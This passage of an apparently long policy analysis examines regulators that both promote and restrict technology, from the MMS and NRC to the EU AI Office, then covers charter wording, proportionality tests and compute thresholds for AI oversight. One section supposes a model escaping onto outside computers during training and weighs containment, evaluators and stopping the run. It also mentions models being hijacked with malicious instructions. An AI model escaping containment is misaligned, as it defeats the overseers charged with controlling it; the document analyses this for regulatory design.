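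Carrigan doubts that structure was the main cause of the MMS's failure. The royalty collectors and the offshore staff worked in different places, with different skills and largely unconnected computer systems. Before 2010, nearly all official criticism of the MMS concerned its royalty collection. If the agency had been sacrificing safety for revenue, one would expect the complaints to be about safety.

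Leasing and safety staff worked much more closely together, and Carrigan thinks a conflict was possible there. But he thinks safety lost out because of politics. From the mid-1990s Congress held no hearings on the MMS's safety regulation and directed budget increases mainly to leasing and evaluating oil reserves. In 2006 it ordered the agency to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. Opinion polls had also moved towards favouring production, and shortly before the explosion President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". Spills had been at historically low levels, though Carrigan points out that a good record can hide the risk of a rare and enormous accident. He argues that a safety-only regulator would have faced the same pressure, and that people would have called it a rogue agency if it had resisted.

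Carrigan explains persuasively where the pressure came from, but may underrate how much the agency's structure added to it. An order to lease eight million acres in a year falls on the people who sell leases, and at the MMS they shared managers and a budget with the inspectors. A separate safety bureau would have had more rigs to inspect, but no leasing target to meet. The MMS also had to consider its own survival. According to the Cato Institute's review of Carrigan's book, Congress almost abolished the agency a little over a decade after its creation, and growing revenue from leases helped secure its future.

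The 2026 merger looks odd given Carrigan's findings. It reunites the leasing and safety staff, who were the more likely source of conflict, and keeps the royalty collectors separate, although he found that they interfered little with safety. But the leasing and safety staff are also the ones who most need to work together. Before the MMS existed, poor coordination between the two older bodies let companies remove oil without reporting it.

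### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the opposite complaint

The NRC has never had a duty to promote nuclear power, and its critics accuse it of wrongly refusing approvals. In an executive order of 23 May 2025, President Trump wrote that the United States had authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two authorised since then had entered commercial operation. He blamed the NRC for guarding against remote risks without regard for the drawbacks of such caution.

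Those figures do not show that the NRC was the cause. Reactor orders collapsed in the 1970s as electricity demand grew more slowly and construction costs rose. Decades later the NRC licensed several reactors that companies never built, and others that a South Carolina utility abandoned half-finished in 2017. Safety rules added to costs, but it is very hard to say how many reactors the country would have built under a more lenient regulator.

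Congress had already responded to the complaint with the ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" civilian nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025, the NRC adopted a new statement that describes its mission as protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

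Trump's order went much further. It set a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050, and required the NRC to meet fixed licensing deadlines and overhaul its regulations. It also required the NRC to shrink its advisory committee of independent reactor experts to the minimum that the law allowed. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners. The NRC has no statutory duty to promote nuclear power, but it has much of the incentive of a promotional agency, because the president wants 400 gigawatts and has shown that he will remove commissioners.

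Most of the results so far concern speed. In December 2025 NRC staff finished the safety review of a reactor that the company TerraPower plans in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months from the date they accepted the application, compared with 27 in the original schedule. Not all of the results are due to the order. Six days after Trump signed it, the NRC approved a small reactor design from another company, NuScale, but staff had been reviewing that design for nearly two years. The months saved appear in the NRC's figures at once, whereas any loss of safety might take decades to appear, so an official who wanted to please the White House would have a reason to put speed first.

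### AI bodies that hold both tasks

The European Commission's AI Office, set up in 2024, both supports the development and uptake of AI and enforces the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. The rules are stricter for developers of the most capable models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

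The European AI Office assigns regulation and promotion to separate units. At its launch, it had one unit for regulation and compliance and another for AI safety, while others handled research, innovation and socially useful applications. All of them answered to one director, inside the Commission department that is also responsible for digital industrial policy. A director in that position can shift staff and attention between regulation and promotion without outsiders noticing. However, the AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model, which makes it harder for the Office to ignore one quietly.

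Most of the companies the Office helps are European start-ups and businesses adopting AI, while most of the frontier developers it regulates are American. By Carrigan's reasoning, this should reduce the conflict, but American companies may suspect the Office of holding back their models to benefit European ones. Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose models, belongs to both groups, and the Office would have the most reason to be lenient with it.

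In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center tests models for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Lutnick also told it to support American innovation and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The Center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency that does not regulate companies, and it tests American developers' models under voluntary agreements.

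Lutnick's announcement described no division between the Center's promotional and testing work. Another part of the Commerce Department administers export controls on AI chips, so the Center avoids the worst conflict because it has no licences to grant or refuse. But the Center depends on companies for access as well as information, because a developer that dislikes its findings can stop cooperating.

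The Center's evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025, shows how promotion can damage trust in even sound work. Its testers found those models weaker than leading American ones and much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. The testing may have been fair, but a foreign government now has an obvious reason to distrust it. An international regulator would need competing governments to believe its findings.

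### Ways to keep the tasks apart

The most thorough remedy is to create separate agencies, as Congress did with the AEC. According to Biber, this is the remedy economists and political scientists recommend most often. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan took nuclear safety regulation away from the ministry that promoted nuclear power and placed it under the environment ministry.

Biber thinks creating separate agencies for different goals has limited uses, because many goals concern the same thing. It would be "just plain silly", he writes, to have different agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same piece of land. They would need another agency to coordinate them, which would face all the old conflicts. For AI the overlap is smaller. Training hospital staff to use a model has little to do with inspecting data centres, so separate bodies could do the two jobs. But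 deciding whether a hospital may have a particular model means considering its benefits and dangers together, and dividing that decision between two bodies would mostly cause delay.

Separate divisions inside one body are cheaper than separate bodies, and states would need only one treaty. The MMS tried this with its royalty collectors, whose independence protected them from the neglect they had suffered at the Geological Survey. But they struggled to get the information they needed from the offshore staff, and in 2007 an official review called for more coordination. Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, identifies coordination failures as a general drawback of separating divisions this way. An international AI body could reduce this problem by letting information pass freely between its divisions, while giving the head of inspection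 a fixed term and the right to report directly to member states. Neither the AI Office's safety unit nor the MMS's inspectors had that kind of independence.

Separate budgets address the incentive more directly. In the 1990s Congress let the MMS keep part of the rent that companies paid on leases not yet producing oil, and critics later saw this as a reason for the agency to go easy on the industry. Carrigan disagrees, because Congress fixed the amount in advance, so approving another lease brought the agency no extra money. The rent also ended once a lease began producing, so an agency that wanted the money would have delayed drilling. The arrangement coincided with the end of years of deep cuts to the offshore budget, which paid for safety regulation.

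Whether a regulator's own decisions change its income matters more than where the money comes from. Under that test, an international AI body could safely take money from AI companies if member states fixed the amount for several years. It should not pay its inspectors from a share of the income that approved models earn. The International Atomic Energy Agency already pays for most of its inspections from members' regular dues and for most of its technical help from voluntary contributions, so a country that gives more for technical help does not get gentler inspections in return.

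Outside review keeps the tasks in one agency but gives someone else a say in its decisions. The arrangements Biber describes range from letting another agency comment on a decision to letting it block one, as when the US Fish and Wildlife Service reviews federal projects that might wipe out an endangered species. Stronger review is more effective but more expensive, because someone has to enforce it and the losing side tends to go to court.

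A requirement to publish assessments can also change an agency from within. Since 1970, US agencies have had to describe the environmental effects of their major projects before starting them. Agencies that had employed mostly engineers and foresters hired biologists and other specialists to write these assessments, some of whom then argued for environmental protection inside the agency. An AI body required to publish a safety assessment of every project it supported might similarly have to employ people who cared whether those projects were safe.

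None of these arrangements protects a regulator from a government determined to get its way, as the treatment of the NRC's commissioners and advisers showed in 2025. An international body would answer to many governments, so it would be harder for any single leader to dismiss its inspectors or set it a target. But the states with the most influence over it would probably be the ones whose companies it inspected.

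## Ranking the two aims: charter wording and proportionality tests

A regulator that both promotes and restricts AI will eventually face a case in which the two aims require opposite decisions, however it divides its staff and money. The states that write its charter can decide in advance which aim takes priority, or leave that decision to its officials. The founding texts for nuclear energy, chemicals and European AI regulation handle the conflict differently, and none quite fits frontier AI.

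### What three founding texts require

Article II of the IAEA Statute, which seventy states signed in October 1956, requires the agency to "seek" to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It also requires the agency to "ensure, so far as it is able" that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. A duty to ensure something is stricter than a duty to seek it, because it normally requires success and not just effort, so the choice of verbs gives security priority. But the words "so far as it is able" remove much of that difference, since an agency that does its best and fails has still done its duty. Article III lists the agency's powers without ranking them, and it uses the single verb "authorized" for both encouraging research and running safeguards.

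The rules for the agency's own projects rank the two aims most clearly. A country that wants materials or equipment must promise not to use them for any military purpose and must accept safeguards. The board considers how useful the project would be, but it cannot approve even a very useful project if the country refuses either undertaking. If the country later breaks an undertaking and does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the board may, but need not, suspend the assistance and demand the materials back.

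This works well only while the country under inspection wants help. The duty to "ensure" covers assistance that the agency provides, requests or supervises, and the agency can inspect anything else only if the states concerned agree. An AI charter with the same wording would give the regulator a firm duty over the models and chips it supplied to poorer members, but not over a frontier developer that had never asked it for anything.

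The Chemical Weapons Convention ranks its aims much more sharply. Under Article I, which appears in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, members undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce or keep chemical weapons. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XI Economic and Technological Development* sets out their duties to carry out the convention in a way that "avoids hampering" economic and technological development, and to "facilitate" the exchange of chemicals, equipment and knowledge. These duties apply only to purposes that the convention does not prohibit, so no government can use a chemical weapon's value for industry to defend it.

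The conflict remains for chemicals that have both peaceful and weapons uses. The OPCW, the convention's inspection body, calls upholding the ban while promoting peaceful exchange "a very delicate balancing-act". Article XI largely imposes a duty of restraint. It forbids members to keep restrictions on peaceful trade among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention, so a government that blocks an export needs a reason that the convention recognises. An AI charter on the same pattern could prohibit building a model to design nerve agents, but that ban would rarely apply to general-purpose models. For those models, officials would have little guidance beyond the instruction to avoid hampering development.

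The EU AI Act has the loosest wording. According to the European Commission's *Article 1*, its purpose is to "promote" the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI, "while ensuring" a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and "supporting" innovation. A lawyer could read "while ensuring" as a condition on promotion or as another aim to pursue alongside it. The word "trustworthy" favours protection, because the text gives no obvious basis for promoting a dangerous product. A company could answer that supporting innovation is a separate aim, which the text does not limit to trustworthy AI.

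Deciding most cases doesn't require settling that argument, because the Act's specific prohibitions and requirements determine what a company may do, while Article 1 states a purpose. Where those rules leave officials a choice, officials apply the principle of proportionality.

### Three decision rules

Words such as "seek" and "ensure" do not specify how much benefit a regulator should give up for how much safety. Formulas can. Let B be the expected benefit of an option, and let R be its risk, meaning the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. A regulator could then follow one of these rules:

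- Safety first: minimise R and, if several options tie, maximise B among them
- Risk cap: maximise B subject to R ≤ L, where L is a fixed limit
- Weighing: maximise B − wR, where w is the benefit the regulator would give up to avoid one unit of risk

Take an invented choice about a single model. The regulator could allow free release, allow release under a licence, or ban the model.

| Option | B | R | B − wR at w = 0.4 | B − wR at w = 1 | B − wR at w = 9 |
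|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free release | 10 | 5 | 8 | 5 | −35 |
| Licensed release | 8 | 1 | 7.6 | 7 | −1 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a safety-first rule, the regulator chooses the ban, the only option with no risk. Under a cap of L = 2, it can't choose free release, so it chooses the licence, which has a higher benefit than the ban. Under weighing, it chooses free release at w = 0.4, the licence at w = 1 and the ban at w = 9. The facts are the same each time, so the choices differ only because of the rule.

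Under safety first, benefit only breaks ties, and exact ties are rare. If engineers cut the risk of the licensed release from 1 to 0.01, the regulator would still choose the risk-free ban and give up all 8 units of benefit. A charter with this rule would leave the regulator very little of its mandate to promote AI. In practice the rule can be less strict, because real bans are rarely free of risk. If people who lost access moved to unsupervised models, as Gomes expects, the ban might have a risk of 1.5, and the regulator would then choose the licence.

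A cap makes the regulator indifferent to any risk below the limit. The regulator would prefer a release with B = 8.1 and R = 1.9 to the licensed release, nearly doubling the risk for about 1% more benefit. A cap on each decision also doesn't limit the total risk. Ten approvals with a risk of 1 each could add up to 10, so the charter would need to cap the total too.

The cap's great advantage is that outsiders can check it. A regulator under pressure to approve more models would have to raise the limit openly or break it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. That is a risk cap without a number, and "unacceptable" is much easier to redefine quietly than a limit of 2.

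Of these rules, only weighing always takes account of both quantities. It is close to cost-benefit analysis, which *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists among the tools of one kind of risk-based regulation. Officials could adjust w to get any answer they liked without having to tell anyone, but the exact weight often matters less than this suggests. In the example, the licence beats free release whenever w is above 0.5 and beats the ban whenever w is below 8. Two governments with weights of 0.7 and 7 would therefore both choose the licence, despite a tenfold difference in the importance they give to risk. They would disagree if free release and a ban were the only choices, so a regulator may do more to settle a dispute by designing a good licence than by arguing about w.

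### Proportionality in EU and trade law

Courts seldom use formulas like these. In EU law, a restriction must pass the proportionality test, which has its treaty basis in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union. The restriction must pursue a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, and be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well. Its burdens must also not be excessive compared with its benefits. Some lawyers count three steps instead of four because they treat the legitimate aim as part of suitability.

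In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the European AI Office, apply the test to the safety evaluations that the EU AI Act requires from developers of the most advanced models. In their account, a measure fails the final step only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit. This is more lenient than weighing at w = 1, which would reject a restriction whose burden even slightly exceeded its benefit.

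Regulators also get some discretion when a decision depends on complex evidence that a court could not judge better in hindsight. Mougan and colleagues trace this to a 1991 case in which the Technical University of Munich had tried to import an electron microscope duty-free. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needed room for judgement on technical questions, but struck down its decision, partly because the experts the Commission consulted lacked the knowledge to assess the microscope. An AI regulator could likewise expect deference only if its staff understood the models they were judging.

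World trade law has a related rule with no balancing step. The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* (1994) covers measures that protect human, animal or plant life and health, such as an import ban to keep out a crop disease. Under Article 5.6, a measure must be "not more trade-restrictive than required" to achieve the level of protection the country has chosen. According to a footnote, a measure breaks this rule only if another measure is reasonably available, achieves the same level of protection, and is significantly less restrictive to trade.

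UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, explains in a course on the agreement that each country chooses its own level of protection. A cautious country may accept almost no risk and restrict trade heavily, as long as no milder measure would give the same protection. This is very nearly the risk cap, since the country sets L and the WTO asks whether the country could have kept noticeably more trade without going above L.

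Article 5.5 of the SPS Agreement limits countries' freedom to set L, their level of protection. They must avoid arbitrary differences between the levels they choose in different situations if those differences result in discrimination or disguised protectionism. A similar clause in an AI charter would be useful because it would make it hard for a member to tolerate a risk from its own developers while refusing the same risk from foreign ones.

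### A training run under the four steps

Suppose a developer is halfway through a training run, and tests suggest that the model can already break into well-defended networks. The regulator fears that somebody will steal the weights, or that the model, which practises on live computers during training, will get into systems outside the company. The regulator could stop the run, require outside evaluators on site, or require stronger containment, such as cutting the training computers off from the internet and limiting who can copy the weights.

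Preventing theft and escape is a legitimate aim under almost any charter. A regulator that wanted to give another member's company time to catch up would have no legitimate aim and should fail at this step, whichever measure it chose. It would be harder to judge a regulator that objected to the run because the world already had enough such models. Lack of need is a recognised ground for limits in drug control, where an international board holds countries to the amounts that medicine and science require. An AI charter would have to state such an aim explicitly before officials could rely on it.

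At the suitability step, officials have to show that each measure would help. Stopping the training run would keep the model from improving, but the half-trained weights would stay on the company's disks, where a thief could still get them. Containment deals with theft and escape directly, at least while the model cannot defeat it. Evaluators prevent nothing by themselves, so they are suitable only if someone can act on what they find. Their tests also have to be informative, and Mougan and colleagues suggest judging a test by whether it is realistic, sensitive to changes in the model's performance, specific to the risk, and rigorous.

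Uncertainty about a measure also counts at this step. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that when the benefit of a system that infers personal attributes depends on the inference being right, doubts about the inference weaken the claim that the system is suitable. Similarly, a regulator that does not know whether containment would hold cannot treat it as fully effective.

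The necessity step is easier to follow with some more invented numbers.

| Measure | Burden | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| No new conditions | 0 | 5 |
| Evaluators on site | 1 | 3 |
| Stronger containment | 2 | 1.5 |
| Stopping the run | 8 | 0.5 |

A milder measure rules out a harsher one only if it is at least as effective. The evaluators are the mildest measure that does any good, but they do not rule out the harsher measures, because here every increase in burden reduces risk further. Each measure is therefore necessary for the level of safety it achieves. Mougan and colleagues reach the same result for three methods of testing whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, none of which makes another unnecessary. HonestCyberEval is cheap, but it gives the model code segments with planted flaws. BountyBench costs more and comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work.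 CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive.

The necessity step therefore cannot settle the choice between containment and a stop unless someone has already fixed the level of safety. Containment is the mildest measure that qualifies if the remaining risk is capped at 2, but only a stop qualifies if the cap is 1. Without a cap, this step rules out only needlessly strict measures, such as stopping a run when containment would leave just as little risk.

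Whether a restriction is wasteful also depends on the threat. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal to cap the load that submissions place on an institution's reviewers, concedes that one part of its scheme is unnecessary wherever simple limits on submissions would be enough. Similarly, if the only danger in the training run were an employee walking out with the weights on a disk, the regulator could not justify cutting the model off from the internet.

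The final step compares burdens with benefits. Going from containment to a stop removes 1 more unit of risk and adds 6 units of burden, so a regulator would have to weigh a unit of risk roughly six times as heavily as a unit of burden for the stop to look reasonable. Mougan and colleagues would also consider the developer's size and how far it had caused its own difficulties. For example, a company that connected a dangerous model to the internet to save time has weak grounds to complain about having to disconnect it.

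A burden that is fair in general can still be excessive for one party. Under the scheme in *Flow-by-Flow*, a submission with eight times the normal review load would have to wait sixteen hours, even if the applicant legitimately needed that complexity. The scheme therefore needs a maximum wait and hardship provisions. A small laboratory that could not afford its own secure facilities would need similar relief, perhaps access to shared ones, since letting it skip containment would leave the danger in place.

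On these numbers, the regulator should require containment and send evaluators to check that it holds. The evaluators could start with simple tests and move to more demanding ones if the model did well. A short pause while engineers installed the containment would probably also pass the proportionality test, but an indefinite stop would not. If the evaluators then found that the model could defeat the containment, no milder measure would work, and the regulator could justify stopping the run.

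### Incomparable values, unknown odds and remote catastrophes

Many lawyers doubt that anyone can weigh things as different as a faster diagnosis for a patient in Nairobi and a safer bank account in Toronto, which have no common unit. In 1988 the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia compared such balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a paper on legal rights for AI systems, acknowledges that some scholars contest the legitimacy of balancing, but notes that the European Court of Human Rights and UN treaty bodies often do it. Mougan and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good method for weighing even the information from a safety test against the cost of running it.

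Balancing does not always need a common unit. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy grades each side as light, moderate or serious, so that a serious danger outweighs a light burden without anyone measuring either. When the grades are equal, he leaves the choice to the legislature. This works for clear cases but not close ones. In the earlier example, a wide range of weights favours the licence, which suggests that many cases are clear. A cap does not avoid the difficulty with close cases, because whoever sets L still has to decide how much benefit a little more safety is worth. The critics are therefore right that the choice of w or L is political, which is a reason for member states to make it openly in the charter instead of leaving it to officials who present it as a calculation.

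The next objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, accept that scientists disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and even about whether the threat exists. Safety first has this problem too, because the regulator still has to know which option has the lowest R.

The usual reply is the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that this is now a general principle of international law and obliges states to regulate AI. That is disputed, and in 2006 a WTO panel noted that no international court or tribunal had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. The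 legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects on more practical grounds. He argues that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, because regulating, not regulating and every compromise between them carry some risk. He accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, but would still take the costs of precaution into account.

Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement is a better model for a charter than a general appeal to precaution. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, a country may act provisionally on what it knows, but it must seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time. In the training-run case, the regulator could order a pause with a deadline and a programme of tests. If it had done nothing to learn the odds, it could not use the fact that they were still unknown to justify an indefinite stop.

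The hardest objection to answer is that anyone could block any model by imagining a bad enough disaster, even a very unlikely one. Suppose a model has a benefit of 8 and a one-in-a-million chance of causing 10 million units of harm. Its risk is then 10, so at w = 1 the regulator must refuse it. If the disaster were a thousand times worse, the risk would be 10,000, and no plausible benefit could outweigh it.

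The regulator can partly solve this problem by counting only the risk that its decision would remove. If rival developers would continue anyway, a refusal might reduce the chance of disaster only from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million. That avoids 1 unit of expected harm but gives up 8 units of benefit. A refusal may also carry a remote risk of catastrophe, for example if the model would have helped to stop a pandemic. The regulator could also treat catastrophe separately, capping its probability and weighing only ordinary harms, so that one enormous number could not outweigh everything else. Somebody would still have to estimate a very small probability, which may be the weakest point of this solution.

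A substantial chance of catastrophe should still count in the decision. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey measured opinion, so it could not establish that the danger is real. But if the true probability were several per cent, catastrophe ought to dominate the decision without any mathematical trick.

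### Who has to prove what

Often neither side can prove its case about a new model, and then the burden of proof decides the outcome. Scholefield and colleagues describe two opposite views on who should bear it. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests that would clearly persuade them and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make biological weapons. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety" instead.

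A safety-first rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that approving its model adds no risk compared with refusing it. That is close to impossible. The UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, the rule would lose most of its force, because officials can rarely prove much about an unfinished model either.

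Developers have a more manageable task under a risk cap, which is to show that the risk with their safeguards in place is below the limit. Righetti's work suggests that some of them could do this fairly easily, since a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect. A model that passes may still be safe, because answering questions about biology is very different from building a weapon, but its developer would need further evidence to show this.

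Once a developer has met the limit, a regulator that wants more conditions should have to justify them. A developer that has not met the limit and objects that the conditions are too harsh should have to identify a milder measure that would work. UNCTAD describes a similar arrangement in trade law. Under the older trade rules, a government had to defend a discriminatory health measure, but under the SPS Agreement the complaining country must prove that the measure breaks the rules. The agreement also treats national measures that conform to international standards as necessary unless someone proves otherwise. An AI regulator could use the same presumption to reward national authorities that followed its standards.

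In a proportionality test, the regulator should have to establish the risk, and the developer should have to establish the benefit and the cost of complying, because each would otherwise be tempted to exaggerate. If the result is still unclear, the regulator should win when the release would be irreversible, and the developer should win when it could quickly switch off access.

Under any of these rules, developers will hold most of the evidence. WTO judges dealt with this problem in a dispute over Japan's tests on imported fruit. The United States complained that it could not prove that no studies supported the tests. The judges answered that it could have asked Japan for the studies, and that Japan's failure to produce any would have been a strong sign that none existed. An AI regulator could treat a developer's missing test results the same way.

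## Review thresholds: which AI development needs permission

A regulator could not apply a proportionality test to every training run in the world, because students train small models in an afternoon and thousands of companies adapt existing ones. A review threshold lets nearly all of this work proceed without permission, so the regulator can spend its time on the few projects above the threshold.

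A single threshold can therefore help the regulator both promote and restrict AI, provided it is set at roughly the right level. If it is too low, harmless projects wait for review and some developers give up. If it is too high, a dangerous model goes ahead without review, which has the same effect as wrongly approving it.

### What makes a good threshold

Ideally, the threshold would be a level of danger, but nobody can measure danger in advance, so the regulator needs a substitute that rises and falls at least roughly with it. Developers must know before they start which side of the threshold they will be on, outsiders must be able to check, and evasion must be difficult or expensive.

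*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute meets these conditions better than any rival measure. A developer can calculate it from either the hardware or the model's design. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so 5,000 of them would need about ten weeks to reach 10^25. For the calculation from design, training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, that the model reads. The Chinese company DeepSeek has said that its V3 model uses 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A company that rents out the chips can check such a total without seeing the model.

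The simplest way to evade a compute threshold is to use less computation, but with the same methods this produces a weaker model. Compute is a less reliable guide to danger. Larger training runs reliably reduce a model's prediction errors, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and models that predict better can usually do more, including more harm. But size doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous, since an enormous model might be harmless and a small one trained on virus genomes might be harmful. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve as an "initial filter". A regulator would use it to choose which models to examine more closely, and would generally rely on that examination to decide which safety measures each model needs.

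### Thresholds in current law

None of the main compute thresholds now in force requires developers to get permission before training a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. Because the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, for reasons such as its abilities or number of users, the threshold mostly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the first argument.

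California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

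### Treaties that would require permission or forbid training

The draft treaties are much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would allow training runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval, require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and prohibit anything larger. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

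Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 10^22 operations because 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform that many. A hobbyist would not reach that number by accident, and models trained on that scale have so far appeared harmless. The 10^24 limit is below the level at which they expect danger from current methods, which leaves some margin for better methods. They admit that nobody knows where danger begins, and they would rather set the limit too low because they think setting it too high could kill everyone.

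In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposes starting regulation at 10^21 FLOP and imposing a ban at 10^24 FLOP. The ban covers possessing and using a system as well as developing it, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and prohibit only further training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. They acknowledge that nobody could stop people from using weights that are already public.

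Permission can also depend on a system's assessed risk, without a fixed numerical threshold. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a protocol that would sort systems into four tiers by risk. Systems with negligible risk to global safety would need no international rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence. Only an international joint laboratory could develop systems with tolerable risk. States would prohibit systems with unacceptable risk until someone found a way to make them safer. Governments would decide how much risk to accept, perhaps by comparison with nuclear plants, where the chance of severe core damage must typically be below one in 10,000 per year. Scientists would then estimate which systems exceeded that level.

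This division of work is sensible, but a developer cannot look up its tier before training. Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect the scientists to use training compute as one proxy, so the implementing rules would probably include a numerical threshold again.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, would use a single compute threshold that national AI safety institutes would set. Audits of models above the threshold would inform any decision to pause development. The treaty would not exempt an international laboratory.

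| Scheme | Where extra duties or review begin | Where a ban begins | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force |
| California and New York laws | 10^26 | None | In force in California; January 2027 in New York |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | Draft |
| Miotti | 10^21 | 10^24 | Draft |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Manageable risk | Unacceptable risk | Draft |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Left to safety institutes | No fixed line; pause if risk is unacceptable | Draft |

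These review thresholds differ by a factor of up to 100,000, although all the numerical ones measure the same thing. The laws in force set high thresholds because crossing them brings paperwork and testing. The treaty drafters set theirs lower, even though crossing it triggers a ban, which is a much greater burden, because they want development to stop well short of a model that does not exist yet.

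### Where current models fall

About 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, and GPT-4 was the first. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models were above 10^24 in mid-2025. These are outsiders' estimates, because developers of leading closed models rarely publish their training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took around 5 × 10^26, which would place it above every threshold in the table. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold but five times the level at which MIRI's ban would begin.

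An agency with a threshold of 10^25 might therefore have had a few dozen models to review over two or three years, which is manageable. Under MIRI's limits, it would have had no frontier models to review, because training one would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities and the American lead, and imposes costs on industry. A health ministry could still use the models of 2025, but it would get no better general-purpose ones, perhaps for decades. Their scheme allows special permission for work such as medical AI, so the loss would fall mainly on uses that need broad ability, probably including finding obscure flaws in old software, as Claude Mythos Preview did.

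Earlier treaties have set limits below existing levels. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. A limit on training compute is harder to maintain, partly because the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

### How the threshold drifts

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek released V3 twenty-one months later, and it did better on most tests with about a sixth of the computation. By then, researchers had found better training methods and better data. V3 fell below Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations, which GPT-4 had exceeded.

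Suppose a capability needs C operations today and the requirement falls r-fold each year. After t years it needs C / r^t, so a tenfold fall takes

t = log 10 / log r

years. The difficulty is knowing r. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall, which they take from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues put the figure nearer sixfold in December 2025. A MIRI analysis from the same month gave a range of 16-fold to 60-fold.

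| Yearly fall | Source | Years for a 10^25 capability to need 10^24 | Years for it to need 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, December 2025, low | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, December 2025, high | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The last column shows how long it would take for a capability that now triggers the EU's rules to fall below MIRI's review line, where no one would need permission to develop it. Depending on the rate, an agency would have more than six years to react or less than two.

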